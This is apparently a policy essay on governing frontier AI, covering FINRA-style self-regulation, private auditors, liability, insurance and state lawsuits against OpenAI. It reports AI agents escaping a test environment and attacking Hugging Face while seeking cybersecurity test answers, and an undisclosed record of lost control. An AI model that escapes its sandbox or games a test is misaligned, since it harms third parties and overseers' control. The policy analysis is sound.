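In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, raises a different problem, presidential control. Gadinis says that since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Trump could therefore fire the head of any AI agency at will. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." The agency's head might refuse a model from a company the president disliked, or approve a dangerous one from a company he favoured.

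This objection is serious, but it does not show that an agency "cannot work". Presidents have always been able to fire the head of the Food and Drug Administration, and drug licensing has survived. Published requirements, career scientists and the right to sue give drug companies some protection, and a statute could give AI developers the same. Some political control may be desirable, since the people who make decisions about a technology this important should be accountable to voters.

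### How a FINRA for AI would work

FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers, is private, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA writes detailed rules, inspects its members, and can fine them or bar them from the business. It pays for this mostly with members' fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and can overturn its punishments, and a firm that loses its appeal to the SEC can go to court.

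In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. A board of independent technical experts would oversee the tests, government agencies and national laboratories would help design them, and industry would pay for the staff and computing power, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The process would go roughly as follows:

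1. A developer submits a model up to 30 days before release.
2. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception.
3. Taking part is voluntary at first.
4. Once the process has proved itself, passing through it becomes a condition of offering a model in the United States.

The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Competitors who agreed among themselves to delay their products would risk breaking antitrust law, so they would need backing from some kind of public authority.

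Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg opposed it in his reported call to Trump. The administration was already considering a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. In July, Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg article saying that the new regulator would report to the SEC, but by September Gadinis was describing a body that would report to a Treasury official.

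The SEC is an odd choice to supervise AI. It knows how to oversee a self-regulatory organisation, but its expertise is in protecting investors, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies in July. The move from the third step to the fourth is a bigger problem, because without a law like those behind FINRA, a developer that disliked a test result could leave.

FINRA tried to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not do this before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power unsupervised. A private AI body that could keep a company's main product off the market would probably face the same challenge, so it would need an agency able to review its decisions quickly.

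### Is FINRA a model worth copying?

Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two critics who consider self-regulation overrated. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official writing for the Roosevelt Institute, argues that it can be a small part of a broader framework but cannot replace one. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, goes further and finds "little evidence" that FINRA adequately polices brokers, even with the SEC backing it.

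The Madoff fraud partly supports Better Markets' position. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his enormous Ponzi scheme, which collapsed in 2008. But the SEC missed it too, despite repeated and detailed tips. The case is a better argument for competent examiners than for choosing a government agency over an industry body.

In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy think a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable choice if its designers first solve several problems. Two of them are a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser of the government's standards institute. They point out that no FINRA inspection has produced a national security secret, whereas an AI body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets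 for spies. The body would also need guaranteed access. At present, a company decides for each release whether outsiders may test the model, and makes testers sign a non-disclosure agreement.

They also worry about who funds the standards. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, but public members can also have conflicts of interest, and these can change over time. They therefore want none of AI companies' money to go to the people who define what "safe" means. Companies would pay for shared testing tools instead. This would protect the standards, but someone else would have to fund the work of writing them.

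Opponents of heavy regulation fear regulatory capture in Stigler's sense, with leading developers helping to write tests that a small rival could not afford. A standard might also require developers to monitor users and be able to withdraw a model, which a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot do. After the Chinese company Moonshot announced a model that rivalled more expensive American systems, David Sacks said that America was "tying itself in knots" by seeking government approval of models. An American body would have little power over a Chinese company that put its weights online.

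FINRA's history gives this fear some support. Its membership fell from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023. Compliance costs probably contributed, but so did the financial crisis and the disappearance of trading commissions. Exempting small developers would solve much of the problem for AI, but it would also exempt any small developer that built something dangerous.

The proposal made little visible progress in the autumn. The administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 2 December Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed a FINRA for AI among ideas people had "floated".

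### Private examiners with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have argued since 2019 for what they call regulatory markets. In *Regulatory Markets*, they write that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but that leaving the rules to industry lets private companies make choices that belong to the public, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster progress.

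Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government sets the result it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve that result, and audits them against it. Companies have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to produce new technology for supervising AI, and hope that the same regulators could work in many countries.

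The plan suits harms that happen often enough to count. A bank's regulator can compare the rate of fraudulent payments this year with last year's, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a good private regulator holds the yearly chance of a disaster at 1%, and a careless one lets it rise to 3%. The good regulator has a 95% chance of going five years without a disaster, and the careless one has an 86% chance. The government could hardly tell them apart by results, so it would have to judge their methods, which requires the expertise it was relying on private regulators to provide.

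Dean Ball's plan, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, differs from regulatory markets mainly because it is voluntary. A developer could choose to let an authorised private body check that it met a high standard of care. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of its models could not sue the developer for damages. The government could authorise several of these bodies, which would try different approaches. Ball would have them examine the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses internally, because he thinks models change too quickly to be a good unit of regulation. Examining the whole company would cover the kind of incident that happened in July.

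The plan's weakness is that companies take part only if they want the protection. If courts rarely made developers pay for what users do, few would join because the protection would be worth little. If courts often did, the protection could be worth billions, and the private bodies would compete to offer it on easy terms. Ball proposes safeguards against this "race to the bottom", but they have to be strong, because a victim would lose the right to sue even if the private body had done its job badly.

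Both ideas have influenced legislation. The Great American AI Act would have the Commerce Department's AI testing centre license "independent verification organizations" to audit frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that a developer would owe $1 million per violation for failing to report a hazard these organizations found. It also quotes industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime".

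California acted on its own on 9 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which is about the same kind of organisation (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The bill came from Fathom, a group where Ball was a fellow (California Senate Rules Committee, *SB 813*, 2026). The law sets out how these organisations can assess AI systems, and a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. Jerry McNerney, the senator who wrote SB 813, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to (Senator McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

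California has a system for approving examiners, but SB 53 does not require developers to hire one. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 without a system for approving the auditors. An auditor there could truthfully report that a company had kept the promises in its safety framework even if those promises were weak.

### What would the examiners check against?

California legislators considered this problem. One version of SB 813 would have had a state commission write two sets of standards, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The minimum set would have covered compliance with existing law, and the advanced set would have reflected the best emerging practice. A public standard makes it easier for an examiner to fail a company whose own framework promises too little.

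Gadinis thinks accounting offers a way to write such standards without a regulator who works for the president. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up an international committee, which at first was little more than a club. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's full-time members had to give up their jobs at accounting firms, and a foundation they did not control paid their salaries. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the foundation but not the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

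The precedent is appealing because the experts gained independence from the companies without coming under one government's control. But a government agency's threat prompted the reform, and accounting standards matter because the law makes companies follow them. The AI version would need a similar law. Accountants had also been keeping books for centuries before anyone wrote an international standard, whereas AI developers are still working out how to measure whether a model is dangerous.

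Some of the skill needed to check frontier models already exists outside the companies that build them. Gadinis reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, found a general way around its safeguards and published the result. In spring 2026 the independent evaluator METR spent a month testing unreleased models at four laboratories. These examples show that outside testers can find useful information, but in both cases the companies had agreed to give them access.

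### When the client pays the examiner

Credit-rating agencies are the usual example of the risk in letting companies choose and pay their own checkers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bundles of mortgages paid an agency to rate them, and could switch to another if they disliked the rating. Moody's later had to downgrade 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis. Bad models and a nationwide fall in house prices explain some of those downgrades, but the agencies also had a strong incentive not to look for problems.

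Company auditors also have a conflict of interest, because they are paid by the companies they check. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron's accounts turned out to be fraudulent, and Andersen collapsed. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, and by creating a board to inspect the auditors. Inspection is still needed, since in 2023 the board found serious gaps in 46% of the audits it reviewed, though it deliberately picked riskier ones.

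An AI auditor would depend more on each client than Andersen did. Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, while an auditor of frontier developers might have only five possible clients. Suppose it earns $5 million a year from one of them and expects to keep the work for ten years. A harsh report could cost it $50 million. If a lenient report had a 5% chance of being exposed, honesty would be more profitable only if getting caught cost the auditor more than $1 billion, which few specialist firms could pay.

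The most useful evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each factory used to choose and pay its own pollution auditor, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit, whatever the true level was. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 in which they assigned auditors at random for a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. They later added a bonus for accuracy. The auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

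The experiment tested these changes together, so it cannot show which one mattered most. Rechecking is also easier for smoke than for AI, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney. But a state could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund without settling any scientific question about AI. FINRA already pools its members' money, though if five developers supplied most of the budget of a similar body for AI, they could still pressure it together.

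The federal government has considered only a milder remedy. The Frontier Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the AI audit industry remains independent of the companies it examines, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. These reports might reveal a problem early, but each developer could still choose its own auditor. Illinois has until 2028 to decide whether its developers should have that choice.

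## Can lawsuits and liability discipline AI developers?

An injured person or an attorney general can sue an AI developer without waiting for a new agency or a new law. Before any verdict, a judge can order the company to hand over documents and its staff to answer questions under oath. If the suit succeeds, the judge can order the company to pay for the harm and change how it operates. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about four months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

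### What a plaintiff has to prove

Suppose an AI agent escapes a developer's test environment and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The patient's family and the state could consider four main kinds of claim.

Negligence is carelessness that injures someone. A family suing an AI developer for negligence over a patient's death would have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been, and that its carelessness caused the death. The developer could not win just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time.

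Product liability covers harm from a defect in a product's design, in the making of a particular item, or in the warnings. In many American states the family would have to prove only that the product was defective when it was sold and that the defect caused the harm, not that the company was careless. Product liability suits a chatbot that millions of people use better than it suits the hospital case, because nobody had bought the agent that escaped.

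Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, however careful it was. Much of product liability and the law on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, work this way. The family would have to prove that the test caused the death and persuade a judge that testing such agents is abnormally dangerous. Judges consider, among other things, whether reasonable care could remove the danger. A developer that has publicly warned that nobody can reliably control advanced AI would find it awkward to argue that reasonable care could do so.

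A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a river. The state would have to prove that the developer's conduct seriously interfered with such a right and affected a considerable number of people, but not that anyone had died. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to end the danger or pay for ending it.

### California's case against OpenAI

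The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved about 700 AI agents and lasted two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and found that they had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Most people whom such an attack puts at risk suffer no injury they could sue over. Bonta therefore used two state laws that let him sue without an injured victim. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke it by assuring the public that its tests were under strict control while using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that the testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone whose computers are connected to the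 internet.

OpenAI told the office of California Attorney General Bonta that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to his complaint. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, Xinhua reports. The gap would help Bonta show that OpenAI's public statements gave a misleading picture. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law, since some of the incidents may have been trivial and no law required the company to publish them all.

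He also accuses the company of obstruction. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes his complaint that it answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, the suit could be worth bringing just to obtain the documents.

SB 53 seems to play little part in the case. Neither the complaint's opening summary nor the California Attorney General's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), mentions it. Bonta may have avoided the law because its definition of a serious incident might not cover the July attack. SB 53 could still come into the case, since a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies, and doing so would breach SB 53 if those policies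 were part of its published safety framework.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, end the nuisance, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from breaking the law. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Together they would owe $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, or $3.5 million if it counted each of the 700 agents in the July attack as a violation.

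Misleading statements could cost far more because they reach so many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted hundreds of thousands of violations. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $5 billion. But a judge could impose less, and would probably want better evidence that the public saw and relied on OpenAI's statements about its research environment.

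*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. As the tug case shows, other companies' failings are not a complete defence, but they matter to policy because an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google.

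OpenAI may also argue that the state is stretching public nuisance too far. Courts disagree about its limits. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that public nuisance does not cover the sale of lawful products. California's courts have been more willing to apply it. In 2017 an appeals court there held three companies liable for promoting lead paint they knew was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. Bonta's case also looks more like a traditional nuisance than either of those, because the danger came directly from OpenAI's experiments, as smoke comes from a factory.

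A public-interest law group sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. How much OpenAI knew beforehand could decide the case. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), an article in The American Prospect, later cited a newspaper report that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

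### When a chatbot's user dies

The law on chatbots is further along because families have been suing over deaths since 2024. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that the app was a defective product with too little protection for children.

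In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She declined at that stage to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, which ended the case before an appeals court could review her ruling. The ruling encourages other plaintiffs, but no other judge has to follow it.

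Character.AI had not relied on Section 230, the law that protects websites from suits over what their users post, but OpenAI did after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued it in August 2025 over his death. OpenAI also blamed his misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The Section 230 argument looks weak, because the law covers information provided by someone else, and a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 hearing that the law would not cover AI-generated text, and both lawmakers who wrote the law have said the same.

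Causation may be a bigger obstacle. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can relieve others of responsibility, and many of the people who died were already unwell. Lawyers therefore plead several theories at once. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines strict product liability for defective design and missing warnings with negligence and unfair competition.

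States have also sued AI developers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which could worry a chief executive more than a fine that shareholders pay. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or other people.

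An attorney general can sometimes get results without going to court. When the Raines sued OpenAI, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and his Delaware counterpart were reviewing the company's plan to restructure. They wrote to its board about children's safety, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Bonta accepted that perfection was impossible but called Raine's death avoidable. He wanted the company to verify users' ages. A company has a strong reason to listen to an official whose consent it needs for a corporate change, but such opportunities are rare.

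### Where liability fails

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets. It could spend $1 billion on security to cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The public would gain $5 billion on average, so the spending is worthwhile. But the company can never lose more than its $50 billion, so the security saves it only $250 million on average. If it cares only about money, it will not spend the $1 billion.

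A victim also has to identify the company responsible. Suppose an attacker gets help from an AI model and deletes the records, and five companies' models are equally likely to have provided the help. The chance that any given company was responsible is 20%. A plaintiff normally has to show that a defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so the victim would lose against all five. In 1980, California's Supreme Court made an exception for women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers took during pregnancy, and allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. Courts have rarely extended that approach to other products.

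Compensation can also come too late to help. It can replace a hospital's computers but not undo a pandemic, and a bad enough disaster might leave no working court to hear the case. Liability therefore works much better for the harms in the chatbot lawsuits, where the victims are identifiable and the companies can pay, than for the catastrophes that worry frontier researchers most.

### Making developers pay for near misses

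One group of proposals would make ordinary suits easier to win. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue the companies that develop or deploy them. Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) describes a bill with the same provisions. The AI LEAD Act would settle by statute whether AI systems are products, a question Judge Conway answered for one app, but Congress has not passed it.

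The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. A judge can presume that a product was defective if the company withholds evidence. A judge can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if this is likely and the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it. These presumptions make claims easier to prove, but the compensation a company can pay is still limited by its assets.

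In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed holding developers strictly liable for harm from dangerous AI activities. When a failure did modest damage but could easily have caused a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money.

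Suppose an escaped agent does $5 million of damage, and there was a one-in-10,000 chance that the same failure would do $1 trillion of damage. If the developer could pay only $100 billion, the other $900 billion would go uncompensated. The expected cost of that uncompensated harm is $90 million, so under Weil's approach the developer would owe $90 million in punitive damages on top of the $5 million. That would give it a good reason to fix the fault before something worse happened.

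However, nobody can measure the one-in-10,000 figure. If the true chance was one in a million, the punitive damages should be only $900,000. Each side would hire experts, and a jury would have to choose between estimates that differ a hundredfold. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 18 times the compensation. Weil's idea would probably need a statute, and even then awards might vary greatly. Still, a rough charge for a near miss could deter better than the present system, in which a lucky developer pays almost nothing.

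### What insurance can and cannot fix

Weil and others would also require developers to buy insurance before they build or release dangerous models. Because an insurer's own money is at stake, it has a reason to inspect the company and charge it more if its security is poor. If the developer in the earlier example had to carry $200 billion of cover, spending $1 billion on security would reduce the insurer's expected loss by $1 billion. A well-informed insurer could pass that saving on as a lower premium. Together with the $250 million the developer would save directly, it would save more than the security cost.

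It would be hard to find $200 billion of insurance cover, which is about twice what Hurricane Katrina cost insurers after adjusting for inflation. Insurers also base prices on past losses, and there has never been an AI catastrophe. Some have started to pull back from the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

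Anthropic made a similar point about its own industry in its November filing for a share offering, cited in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much harm that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover it. Share prospectuses tend to list every danger because they are written to protect companies from later claims by investors, but this warning is consistent with the arithmetic.

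The insurance system for nuclear power offers a partial solution. Under a 1957 law, each American reactor operator now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators must contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to care about the others' safety. A similar fund for AI would give five rival developers a reason to report one another's dangerous practices. However, the law also caps the industry's liability at that total, and the Japanese government's estimates of the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster are many times higher. The public bears the risk above the cap, so companies again have too little reason to prevent it.

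Liability insurance does nothing about harms that nobody can trace to a company, because an insurer pays only when its client is liable. It can also make a company less careful if the insurer cannot tell good security from bad. To tell the difference, an insurer would need much the same tests as a government examiner, and those tests are still immature.

### Orders to delete a model

A court or agency can also take away what a company gained by breaking the law. The FTC has made several companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face recognition models trained on users' pictures. In 2022 it made the diet company WW delete algorithms built on children's data, and its 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid included a similar requirement.

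Having to delete a model could threaten a frontier developer far more than a fine. A company that spent $1 billion training a model would lose that investment and the model's revenue. It usually could not just remove the tainted data from the model, because training spreads each item's influence across billions of numbers.

That severity also makes the remedy hard to use. The companies in these cases agreed to the orders, so it's unclear whether a judge would impose one on a developer that fought back. Judges refused to break up Google partly because they feared harming people who relied on it, and they would have the same worry about a model with hundreds of millions of users. The FTC's cases were also about data, so a court would need another legal basis for destroying a dangerous model whose developer had obtained its data lawfully. And if the developer had already published the model's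 weights, people could keep using the copies they had downloaded.

### Is existing law enough?

Wimbish and Dayen ask in a subheading, "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" They think a mass panic about AI is the worst time to make policy. They suspect that some executives may want to slow down because their companies are spending heavily, rather than for safety, and they see the companies' plans to coordinate as the start of a cartel. Their warning is useful to legislators because a badly written safety law could protect the companies from competition or from suits they now face.

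The new cases provide some support for the idea that lawsuits can discipline AI developers. Bonta's office argues that long-standing laws against deceiving and endangering the public apply to OpenAI even if its technology is new. General laws can also cover behaviour that SB 53 may miss.

But plaintiffs are now asking judges to make decisions that a regulator would normally make, and they want different things.

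| Plaintiff | What it asked for | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, in a motion filed in September 2026 | No new models without outside oversight | OpenAI |
| Eight states, in October | No self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values | OpenAI |
| Four nonprofits, in November | No further development of the most advanced models | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division |
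| California, in November | An end to the alleged unlawful practices and the nuisance | OpenAI |

Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A judge in a rural Florida county could therefore decide how OpenAI builds models used worldwide, while judges elsewhere apply different tests to the same models. None of these judges has a staff of AI experts. OpenAI's Pusateri argued that policy should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company", which is a fair point, though it also serves OpenAI's interests.

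Claims Journal reports that after Florida filed its motion, Pusateri said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The July attack had already given the company a reason to pause, so the pause is poor evidence that the lawsuit changed the company's behavior.

The nonprofits are asking for the most and are probably the least likely to succeed. They rely heavily on AI executives' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity, and ask the court to stop the companies from "developing or deploying new AI models" (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). A private plaintiff can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court has let organisations count what they spend on responding to an unfair practice, so the nonprofits may meet that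 requirement. They would still have to persuade a state judge to halt a whole industry when Congress has chosen not to.

Lawsuits can also deter companies from offering useful products. In the 1980s, lawsuits helped drive several vaccine manufacturers out of the American market, although their products saved many lives. Congress set up a compensation fund in 1986 and moved most claims out of the ordinary courts. An AI developer that feared a huge verdict over one bad answer might stop its chatbot from discussing health at all, and users would lose the good advice too.

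Inconsistent rulings are less of a problem when courts award damages than when they issue orders about future models. If juries in two states award different amounts for a death, the company can pay both, and appeals or settlements gradually bring the amounts closer together. But a company cannot train one model to comply with conflicting orders.

Bonta does not seem to think existing law is enough either. In September he and attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for mandatory federal oversight of safety testing and for government investigators with direct access to companies' records. They also asked it to preserve the states' power to enforce their own stricter laws, according to the California Attorney General's office.
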